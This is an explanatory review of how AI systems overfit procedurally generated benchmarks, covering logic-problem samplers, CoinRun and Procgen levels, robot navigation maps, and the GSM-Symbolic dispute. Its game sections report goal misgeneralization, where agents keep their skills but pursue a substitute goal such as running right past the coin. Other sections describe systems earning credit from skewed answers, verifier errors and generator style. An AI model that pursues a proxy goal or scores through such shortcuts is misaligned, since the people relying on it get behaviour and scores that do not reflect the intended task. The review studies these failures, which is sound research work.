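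Enström and colleagues asked whether a model that produces a proof, rather than answering at once as BERT had to, would still learn the shortcuts. They used BART, a model about the same size as BERT that can generate text, in a system called SIP-BART. The network reads the problem and outputs one rule that applies. An ordinary program then applies that rule, adds the conclusion to the facts and returns the updated problem to the network. This repeats until the network outputs True or False.

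They trained a separate SIP-BART on each of RP, LP and balanced RP, and tested each on all three. All nine overall accuracies were above 99.8%. The lowest accuracy at any single depth was 99.25%, for the LP-trained system on balanced RP at depth 6. When they repeated the BERT experiment, the RP-trained classifier scored 50.0% on LP at that depth. So learning from these samplers does not inevitably produce the failure that Zhang and colleagues found.

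The cause of the difference is less clear. SIP-BART's network has an easier task because it only has to find a rule whose conditions are among the facts, while the program keeps track of the proof. It also trained on almost four million single steps. Enström and colleagues trained a second system, WP-BART, to write the whole proof by itself, and it still learned shortcuts. Trained on RP and tested on LP, it scored 75.2% overall, below the plain BERT classifier's 84.7%. But WP-BART's training proofs ran backward from the query and SIP-BART's ran forward from the facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outside program.

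The satisfiability study suggests that a network can manage without such a program. Its models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, learned from 500,000 formulas together with a solver's complete working, including wrong turns and backtracking. They answered at least 99.1% of test formulas correctly for each of three samplers when the number of variables was in the same range as in training. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* contrasts this with the BERT result. However, accuracy fell drastically on formulas with more variables than in training, so the models had not learned a general method. One model, trained on a sampler that favours some symbols over others, answered 99.8% of the paired formulas correctly, but only 86.1% of its solutions were correct at every step.

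*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) reports that an early version of its generator accidentally added an extra, chain-breaking element only to problems with a negative answer. A model trained to give only the answer used this element instead of learning the rules of inference, while a model trained to write out its reasoning behaved much as it did with other data.

More recent experiments show that the written reasoning steps can themselves follow patterns in the generated problems. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model trained on problems that shift letters through the alphabet twice was given one that required a single shift of 13 places. It padded its reasoning to the length it had seen in training and answered AABD, the original letters, instead of the correct NNOQ. Two shifts of 13 places return every letter to where it started, so the model had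 apparently solved a two-shift problem like those in its training.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines models trained only on valid solutions to generated school mathematics problems. As the test problems moved further from the training distribution, a correct answer became weaker evidence that the steps leading to it were valid, and doubling the amount of training did not change this. Every training question the generator produced asked for the one quantity on which nothing else depended. A model could therefore learn either to work out what the question needs or to follow the chain of calculations to its end, and both methods would fit the training data.

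Researchers trained these models on a single generator. The evidence about large commercial models is less direct, because nobody outside the companies knows what data the models were trained on. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, found that the reasoning models of mid-2025 still failed on problems that people find easy, and named statistical shortcuts as one of the causes.

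Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this more precisely with *JustLogic*, a generated test in which a model reads a paragraph of premises and must label a statement true, false or uncertain. They wrote a fixed rule that does not chain premises together. It answers "uncertain" if the statement does not occur in the paragraph and otherwise guesses from the wording of the negations. With access to the generator's symbols, the rule scores 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten models they tested. Using only the visible text, it scores 71.8%.

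An April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on the whole test and 83.2% on the items where the rule is wrong. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, fell from 80.9% to 66.2%. The 18 human participants scored higher on those items than on the rest.

These drops probably overstate how much the models use the shortcut. About nine tenths of the items where the rule fails have true or false as the answer, and such items are harder for every model because they require a proof. GPT-5.5 scores 85.1% on all true and false items and only about 2 points lower where the rule fails. R1 drops 8 points by the same comparison, but it answered only about 70 items where the rule fails, so chance could account for much of that drop. The effect seems to be small in the strongest model of this group, though a developer could increase it by training on the generator, which is public. Chen and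 colleagues acknowledge that regenerating JustLogic's items would help after a leak but would not prevent a model from fitting the generator.

### Five things a system can fit

The first is how often the generator produces each kind of instance and which properties it produces together. Examples are the number of rules in RP and the coin's position in CoinRun, which was always at the far end of the training levels.

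*Skewed answers* are simpler to exploit, because a system doesn't have to look at the problem. WP-BART, trained on LP, scored 76.5% on the depth-6 problems of RP, although it recognised only 3% of the provable queries. It reached that score by answering False nearly every time, which was the correct answer to most of the problems.

*Missing cases* let a system succeed with a method that works only on the items the generator produces. In JustLogic, the statements labelled "uncertain" come from outside the argument, so the premises normally don't mention them. A model that answers "uncertain" for this reason is correct. But the generator isn't designed to produce the harder case, in which the premises mention a statement but don't settle whether it is true, so failing to handle that case barely lowers a model's score.

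*Verifier errors* let a system get credit for a wrong answer that the checking program expects. In JustLogic, 28 of the 7,000 labels disagree with an independent logic checker, so learning those mistakes could add at most 0.4 points to a system's score. Errors can be far more common in other tests, and some puzzle tests have included instances with no solution.

Finally, a generator can have a *recognisable style*. JustLogic puts nearly all of its true and false statements into a phrase such as "the claim that … holds true", but only 38% of its uncertain ones. A program given the statement without the premises can use this difference to separate the uncertain items from the others with 84.6% accuracy. Language models that write test items also have habits of wording, which are harder to list because no one chose them.

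## What did procedurally generated games show?

An agent trained on generated game levels can fail in two ways. It may memorise its training levels and do badly on new levels from the same generator, or it may overfit to the generator and do badly on levels from elsewhere. Researchers have found both problems, and training on more levels fixed only the memorisation.

### Too few levels

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin earns a reward. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at OpenAI trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level in every attempt, about two million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, so those with fewer levels replayed them more often.

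The gap between an agent's score on its training levels and its score on new ones measures overfitting. Overfitting was substantial with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeable with 16,000. The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels did best on new ones. A better network architecture also raised scores on new levels, as did several standard methods that discourage a network from fitting details of its training data. Adding randomness to the agent's moves helped more than any of those methods.

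In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended this work to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun. As their standard test of generalisation, they train an agent on 500 levels of a game, around the number at which agents start to generalise, and then test it on the game's full range of levels. When they varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels, agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Beyond a certain size, larger training sets also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because the levels vary in difficulty and so form a natural curriculum.

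Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels instead of freshly sampled ones. The agent always began on the same first level, moved on to the next when it succeeded, and went back to the start when it failed. In principle it could see any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents are trained in roughly the same way on the older Atari benchmark, for years the usual test in this field, so a good Atari score may reflect memorised routes.

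The case for procedural generation is strong because researchers can keep adding levels until the gap between training and test performance closes, and compare how many levels each method needs. An earlier benchmark split the levels of the commercial game *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets, but it had so few levels that agents struggled to generalise and progress was hard to measure. However, the test levels in CoinRun and Procgen come from the same generator as the training levels, so closing the gap rules out only memorisation.

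### Levels designed by people

Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, warned that training on generated levels can lead to "overfitting on a higher level", that is, to the generator. They could test for it because they used four arcade games that each came with five human-designed levels. They studied those levels and then wrote a generator for each game:

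- *Zelda*: the player has to take a key and leave through a door without getting killed. The generator builds a maze, removes some of its walls at random, and puts the key, the door and the enemies far from the player.
- *Frogs*: the player has to cross roads and rivers to a goal at the top of the screen. The generator stacks rows of road, water and forest, then adds cars and floating logs.
- *Solarfox*: the player never stops moving and has to collect gems while dodging bullets. The generator puts the player in the middle, places gems in one part of the map and repeats the pattern in the other parts.
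- *Boulderdash*: the player has to collect at least ten gems and reach a door while avoiding enemies and falling boulders. The generator makes a cave and scatters everything else in it at random.

A difficulty setting between 0 and 1 controls the number of dangers and collectable objects and how complicated the layout is. Each generator can produce around 10^8 different levels at low difficulty and around 10^24 at high difficulty, so no agent could run out of new ones.

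Some agents trained only at difficulty 1. Others trained at a difficulty that started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss, so it stopped rising once an agent won only half its games. For each game, the table shows the scores of the agent that did better on hard generated levels, as shares of the maximum possible score.

| Game | Training | Hard generated levels | Human levels, average | Human levels, range |
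|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | fixed difficulty | 63% | 64% | 45–76% |
| Zelda | adaptive | 66% | 29% | 11–47% |
| Boulderdash | fixed difficulty | 28% | 14% | 10–20% |
| Frogs | adaptive | 57% | 0% | 0% |

In Frogs, the score equals the win rate, so the agent won 57% of the hard generated levels and none of the human ones. In Zelda, it scored 4.51 of a possible 6.87 points on hard generated levels. It scored between 1.90 and 3.74 on four of the five human levels, and 0.88 of a possible 8.00 on the other. In Solarfox, the skill carried over almost completely to the human levels, but that result comes from one training run, while the other games had four.

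An unlimited number of generated levels didn't make up for the levels being the wrong kind. Justesen and colleagues also trained a Zelda agent on just four of the human levels, far too few by the standard of CoinRun, and it scored 1.91 on the fifth. After the same 60 million steps, the agent trained on generated levels with adaptive difficulty scored 0.96 on that level, and the one with fixed difficulty scored −0.62, worse than random play. This comparison uses only one test level.

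### Why the games differ

Justesen and colleagues compared the generated levels with the human-designed ones by producing 1,000 hard levels for each game, reducing every level to two numbers that capture as much of the variation as possible, and looking for clusters. The Solarfox levels formed three clusters according to the colours of their gems, and the human levels fell into two of them. All five human Boulderdash levels were far from the generated ones, probably because their designers left a fixed amount of open space while the generator made caves of many shapes. In Frogs, the human level furthest from the rest has a river in the row where the player starts. The generator could not have produced this level because it always starts the player on an empty row.

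Solarfox levels may also be easier to generate well. The map has no walls to navigate, so generated levels differ from human-designed ones mainly in where the gems are, and an agent needs to do little besides collect gems and dodge bullets. In Zelda, the agent had learned to avoid and kill enemies reliably but only sometimes took the key and left the level, so it had less skill to carry over to new mazes.

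However, the clusters explain only part of the results. The other four human Frogs levels are close to a small cluster of generated ones, yet the agent lost them all. Justesen and colleagues say the reason isn't clear. None of the human Zelda levels was an outlier, but the agent's share of the maximum score still fell by more than half. Describing each level by two numbers may leave out features that matter for play, such as the length of the route to the key. The human levels may also be harder. An agent trained on four of the Zelda levels scored 82–90% of the maximum on them, so the network could learn to play them, though it had probably memorised them.

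Both the range of possible levels and the way they were sampled affected what agents learned. In Solarfox, the adaptive difficulty never reached the hard levels, and the agent learned to hover around its starting point, most likely because easy levels have gems there. It scored 21.40 on hard generated levels, compared with 32.43 for an agent trained on them from the start. In Frogs, however, the agent trained only on hard levels won none of them, so it needed easy levels to learn.

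An agent trained on one difficulty setting of a generator can fail on another setting of the same generator. After 60 million training steps on the hardest Zelda levels, an agent scored 3.56 of 6.87 points on new levels of that difficulty. On levels at difficulty 0.5, it scored 0.27 of 4.40, about the same as random play. After 100 million steps, though, it scored 3.05 on the easier levels.

### The coin at the end of the level

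The best-known case of overfitting to a game generator comes from CoinRun. Its generator always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent that learns to reach the coin and an agent that learns only to move right earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, ten times as many as Procgen agents needed to stop memorising. They then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

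Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. This differs from the failures in Frogs and Boulderdash, where the agents mostly died.

Another million levels with the coin at the far right would not have helped, because in those levels running right also gets the coin. But when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often. An agent that runs right and ignores the coin will still bump into perhaps half of the moved coins by accident, so it loses only about 1% of the possible reward. That was apparently enough to change what the agents learned.

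Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and ten training runs. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere, including the 80% where they had never seen one. So agents can learn the intended skill from a generator with a large gap in coverage, as long as it breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level.

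Breaking the link is sometimes harder. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents found cheese elsewhere more often as the region grew, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

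In a third game, an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Only the proportions of keys and chests had changed from training, as with the two samplers of logic problems in SimpleLogic.

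In CoinRun, the coin was next to a wall at the end of the level, so an agent that had learned to go to the wall would behave the same as one that had learned to go right. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Yet the *critic*, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so the same agent had learned two different substitutes for the coin.

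Random coin positions are also a weaker test than they seem, because an agent that only travels right will run into many of the coins. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a normally trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.1% of them. A baseline program that ignored the screen and picked randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the 3.6-point difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one of their examples, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

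Shah and colleagues have better evidence that the agent ignores the coin. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned nearly the same reward. Langosco and colleagues used a similar comparison and found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had some influence in their version. A member of Langosco's group confirmed to Armstrong's group that the two groups had used different baselines, which makes their figures hard to compare. Armstrong and colleagues had an interest in a low score for the ordinary agent because they were presenting a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI, which got the coin in 71.7% of levels after a person had chosen between two candidate goals. But their baseline is simple enough for anyone to rerun.

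### Seeds and controllable factors

These researchers had to change CoinRun's code to move the coin. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider this a general defect of benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone. Of the 55 environments they reviewed, 21 used procedural generation, many of them together with features the user can set. They argue that the purely procedural approach "is not conducive to progress" in generalisation research.

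In a purely procedural environment, they point out, the user controls only the seed, and seeds have no structure: seed 5 is no more like seed 6 than like seed 9,000. The researcher can therefore only decide how many levels to train on: one, a small set such as Procgen's 500, or all but a few held-out levels. Testing on a subset of levels only approximates the result for the full range. When the agent trains on all but a few levels, the test measures little beyond whether it has avoided memorising. If a new method raises the score, researchers can't tell whether the agent copes better with longer levels, faster monsters or different colours unless they label the levels or take the generator apart.

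Kirk and colleagues want environments with *controllable factors*, which are features that the researcher can set directly. They give the example of a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. The agent never sees both change together. The researcher can then run three kinds of test:

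- *Interpolation* uses settings from the training range, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 1.
- *Combinatorial interpolation* uses values that the agent has seen separately but never together, such as friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5.
- *Extrapolation* uses values outside the training range, such as friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5.

Shah and colleagues' experiment with the last 20% of the level is an extrapolation test of this kind, with the coin's position as the factor. The test would not have been possible with the original CoinRun or with a new set of seeds.

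Kirk and colleagues say that some procedural generation is still necessary to get enough variety, and they recommend combining it with manual design. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify as much of a dungeon as she wants and let the program fill in the rest. They also think that testing on held-out generated levels should be standard throughout reinforcement learning, because the previous norm was to test agents in the same environment they had trained in.

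This argument is convincing about diagnosis but less so about progress, since Procgen let researchers measure memorisation across many games, which they could hardly do before. Controllable factors are also limited because someone has to think of each one. A version of CoinRun with settings for colour, length and number of monsters would have met much of the demand for such controls and still missed the problem with the coin. Human-designed levels can reveal problems that nobody listed, but the cause may stay unclear, as it did in Frogs. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, has also objected to level generators as tests of general ability.

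### Four generators for one robot

The usual argument for procedural generation has changed little since Procgen. In its review of earlier work, *DiscoGen* (2026) credits procedural generation with producing agents that generalise over a distribution of levels instead of just fitting the levels they have seen. That is correct, but it only concerns memorisation. Some recent work also tests agents outside the training generator. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, includes human-designed LaserTag levels and Formula 1 racing tracks in its evaluation.

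In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) directly compared four map generators by training a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal using a laser scanner. One generator scatters obstacles over open ground, one builds mazes, and one connects random points with corridors that meet at odd angles. The fourth assembles maps from tiles and produces the widest variety, including warehouses, caverns and labyrinths. They trained one control program on each generator and a fifth on all four, then tested every program on 1,000 maps from each generator. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the average over the three generators that a program was not trained on.

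| Trained on | Open | Maze | Corridors | Tiles | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 34.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 64.0 |
| Corridors | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 75.0 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 83.7 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | – |

The program trained on open ground had the highest score on its own generator, 99.5%, but did worst on the others, partly because a high score on open ground requires little skill. In mazes it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall 96.7% of the time. The program trained on mazes had learned to move at a speed that worked between walls. Without walls nearby, it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out. The most varied generator, rather than the hardest, produced the most general skill.

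The program trained on tiles succeeded on 98.7% of open maps, but the program trained on open maps succeeded on only 50.5% of tile maps. The total variation distance between two generators is the same in both directions, so it alone can't predict how well a skill will transfer.

Jestel and colleagues emphasise the program trained on all four generators, which had the best average, 91.5%. They conclude that a diversity of generators is essential for generalisation. The average doesn't test this, because all four generators had supplied training maps, but it does show that one program can learn all four kinds of map with almost no loss on any of them. To find out whether a mixture helps on a new kind of map, they would have to train on three generators and test on the fourth. Until someone does that, the last column is better evidence, and it favours variety within a generator.

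Some of the programs also ran on a real robot. The program trained on all four generators crossed a room with tables, traffic cones and footballs, none of which had appeared in the simulator. In a maze-like course it drove into the same dead end twice and never reached the goal. A version with memory entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another and then found the way. These were only a few runs, but the failure probably has little to do with the generators, because the program without memory also ran out of time on 19.1% of the simulated mazes, even though it had trained on mazes. In a separate comparison in the simulator, adding memory raised the success rate on mazes from 70.3% to 81.0%.

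## What do generated mathematics and puzzle benchmarks show about language models?

Many language models from 2024 scored lower on generated variants of school mathematics problems than on the originals. The researchers who reported this suspected that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. Later analyses found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and that the drop for most individual models was too small to distinguish from chance.

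### The 2024 results

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used templates to generate 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions. They arranged these into 50 sets, each with one variant of every original question. They tested 21 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four OpenAI models.

Every set requires the same solution steps, yet scores varied from set to set. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the variant scores. Changing only the names in a problem affected scores less than changing the numbers. Memorisation could explain this difference, because a remembered answer is still correct when only the names change, but so could weak arithmetic.

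Mirzadeh and colleagues also altered the templates themselves. In some they added one or two clauses that change the calculation, such as a further drop in the per-minute price of a phone call. In others, which they called GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from his total. The table gives the accuracy of five models in percent.

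| Model | Originals | Variants | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Irrelevant clauses lowered models' performance, and worked examples mostly failed to restore it, even when all eight examples were variants of the question being asked. Some weaker models did improve considerably with the examples.

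Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. For the strongest models, the evidence for this comes almost entirely from tests that added irrelevant clauses to the problems. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when the names and numbers changed, and o1-preview did as well with two additional relevant clauses as without them.

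### How much variation chance produces

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the spread between sets is not unusual. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, its number of correct answers out of 100 has a variance of 100·p(1 − p). For Gemma 2 9B, with p = 0.791, that gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The measured standard deviation was lower, at 3.0, probably because a template that is easy for the model is easy in every set. In 50 draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3.0, the highest and lowest differ by about 13 points on average, close to the reported gap.

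Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores vary more on harder versions, and took this as a sign that pattern matching was becoming more difficult. But the variance due to chance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer, and this is largest when p is one half. A model's scores will therefore vary more as its accuracy falls from 80% towards 50%, whatever the reason for the fall.

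The strength of the evidence for a real drop depends on how one treats the original score. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions and has an error of its own. Gemma 2 9B's 50 variant scores average 7.9 points below its original score, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so on this test the evidence looks overwhelming. If the original questions were simply a 51st set from the same templates, their score would be 2.6 standard deviations above the average of the other 50, which is still unusual but much weaker evidence.

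Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both scores. They called a difference significant if, with no real difference, a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. They then tested seven models as a group, one from each family so that near-copies wouldn't count twice. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They considered this weak evidence for a general drop. On GSM-NoOp, every model did significantly worse.

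Two of the four significant results for individual models probably come from a mistake in the published table. Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version have the same variant score, 25.6 with a standard deviation of 3.25, although they scored 50 and 33 on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a variant score. Someone may have copied the figures from one row to the next. In a later rerun, Gemma 7B scored 47.7 on the variants, almost the same as on the originals. Llama 3 8B did worse on the variants than on the originals, whereas in the published table it did better.

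In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that whether someone answers a question correctly depends on whether they have understood it, whatever names it uses. If a pupil scores 50% on a test by answering all the primary-school questions correctly and none of the secondary-school ones, it would be misleading to describe each answer as a coin toss. Gemma 2 9B doesn't behave like this pupil, because it got some questions right with the original names and wrong with different ones.

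This is a fair reply about consistency, and the spread between sets supports it, since a perfectly consistent model would score the same on every set. But the reply doesn't show that the variants lower scores, because a model that makes a careless error in one problem out of ten would be equally inconsistent on originals and variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people also make such errors, but they think these errors are very rare in sums this simple.

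### A second analysis, with the size of the numbers included

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model. It has the form

log( P(correct) / P(wrong) ) = a + b·V + u_t,

where V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and u_t is a random term for how easy template t is. Because an original and its 50 variants share the same u_t, the coefficient b compares questions with the same underlying problem. The number e^b is an *odds ratio*. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer are half as large for a variant, so where a model has an 80% chance on the original, it has a 67% chance on the variant. To measure the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on a random selection of whole templates.

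Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The difference was statistically significant for eight models. After a correction for running 20 tests, it remained significant only for Phi-2, which fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

Długosz and colleagues seem right that the original conclusion was premature, but their result doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop of 7.1 points was not statistically significant, and with only 100 original questions, a five-point drop in one model is too small to detect reliably. Nearly all the models dropped, so there is probably a common cause, which could be that the original questions are easier.

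The originals might be easier partly because their numbers are smaller. Długosz and colleagues extracted the whole numbers from all the problem texts and found that those in the variants were systematically larger. At the point where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers below a given size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the range of numbers does not increase significantly, but they widened some ranges to get enough instances and reported more three-digit answers.

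Ivanova and colleagues had already found an example of this in the template that illustrates the 2024 paper. The original problem has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template draws between 100 and 500 toys and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it cannot produce the original problem. They used a separate addition test to estimate how often a model would get all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values and 82.1% with the template's ranges. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it fell only from 99.0% to 98.2%.

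To correct for large numbers, Długosz and colleagues gave every question a number load,

γ = Σ log₁₀(n), summed over the whole numbers n written as digits in the text.

The first draw from the cooking template contains 8, 40, 7 and 120, so its γ is 5.43. The second contains 9, 45, 11 and 180, so its γ is 5.90. Making one of the numbers ten times larger raises γ by 1. Długosz and colleagues added γ to the mixed-effects model, so b now compares originals and variants with the same number load. The table shows the eight models in which the effect was significant before γ was added.

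| Model | Drop (points) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, corrected | p-value, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral 7B | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
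| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |

After the correction, the effect stays significant in four models and loses significance in the other four. A small change can be enough to lose significance, as in Gemma 2B, whose odds ratio only moves from 0.42 to 0.49. Measured by the logarithm of the odds ratio, the correction removes about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini, 40% in Mistral, about a fifth in Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B Instruct, and almost none in the other three. Larger numbers therefore explain some of the effect, but in most of these models they seem to explain less than half. The correction may be too weak, since γ ignores fractions, decimals and the type of calculation.

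To deal with arithmetic more directly, Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short Python function for each problem and then ran the functions. Phi-2 now scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its 20-point drop disappeared. Evidently it could set up the variants as well as the originals and had been failing at the arithmetic. It may have done the original arithmetic better because the numbers are smaller, but it may also have remembered some of the results from its training data. The correction for γ left most of the drop in place, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

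For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the other prompts, including two that only reworded the worked examples. Długosz and colleagues suggest that two of the five, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, had relied on patterns from their training data. The rewording results are hard to interpret for Llama 3 8B. It often gave no answer, and its score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% with one rewording and 16% with the other, which left little room for a further drop on the variants.

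### What a drop on generated variants can mean

A model can score lower on variants because it had memorised the originals, because it is weak at arithmetic, or because the generator produces harder questions. These causes overlap, since weak arithmetic hurts more when the generator draws larger numbers. Let O be a model's score on the published originals and V its score on the variants. Suppose there were also a set of new questions as hard as the originals that no model could have seen, and let H be the score on it. Then

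O − V = (O − H) + (H − V).

O − H measures how much the model benefits from having seen the originals, and H − V measures the shift in the generator. If a model scored O = 87, H = 84 and V = 79, then 3 points of the 8-point gap between O and V would be due to familiarity with the originals and 5 to the generator. Giving the model a calculator and measuring H and V again would show how much of the 5 points is due to arithmetic.

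The GSM-Symbolic experiments supply O and V but not H, which is why the dispute has lasted. An easy substitute for H would be to redraw each template's variants with numbers matched to the original. Researchers could also write new questions in the style of GSM8K and keep them private, as was done for the GSM1K benchmark in 2024.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many of the supposedly irrelevant clauses could reasonably affect the calculation, which could make some of the generator's answers wrong. The GSM-NoOp questions were not public, so the study used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for GSM-Symbolic problems, producing 945 usable questions. A second model, GPT-5.5, classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. One clause it rejected says that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers,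 which plausibly changes his total.

On the unfiltered questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed about the same drop as in the 2024 paper. On the 117 filtered questions, they lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. The test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so at least for that model, two years of progress can't explain the smaller loss.

A strong model approved the clauses, so the filter may have favored ones that strong models find easy to ignore. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Opus, as a second judge, kept 36%. Agreement between the two was poor, but the drop disappeared with either model's selection. Ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the 2024 paper. One problem gives the current prices of school supplies that Liam buys and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. When asked what he should pay now, o1-preview wrongly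 subtracted 10%.

### Puzzles that had no solution

In 2025, several of the same researchers at Apple tested models on puzzles whose size they could adjust. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They chose four puzzles:

- *Tower of Hanoi*: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.
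- *Checker Jumping*: swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing*: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- *Blocks World*: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

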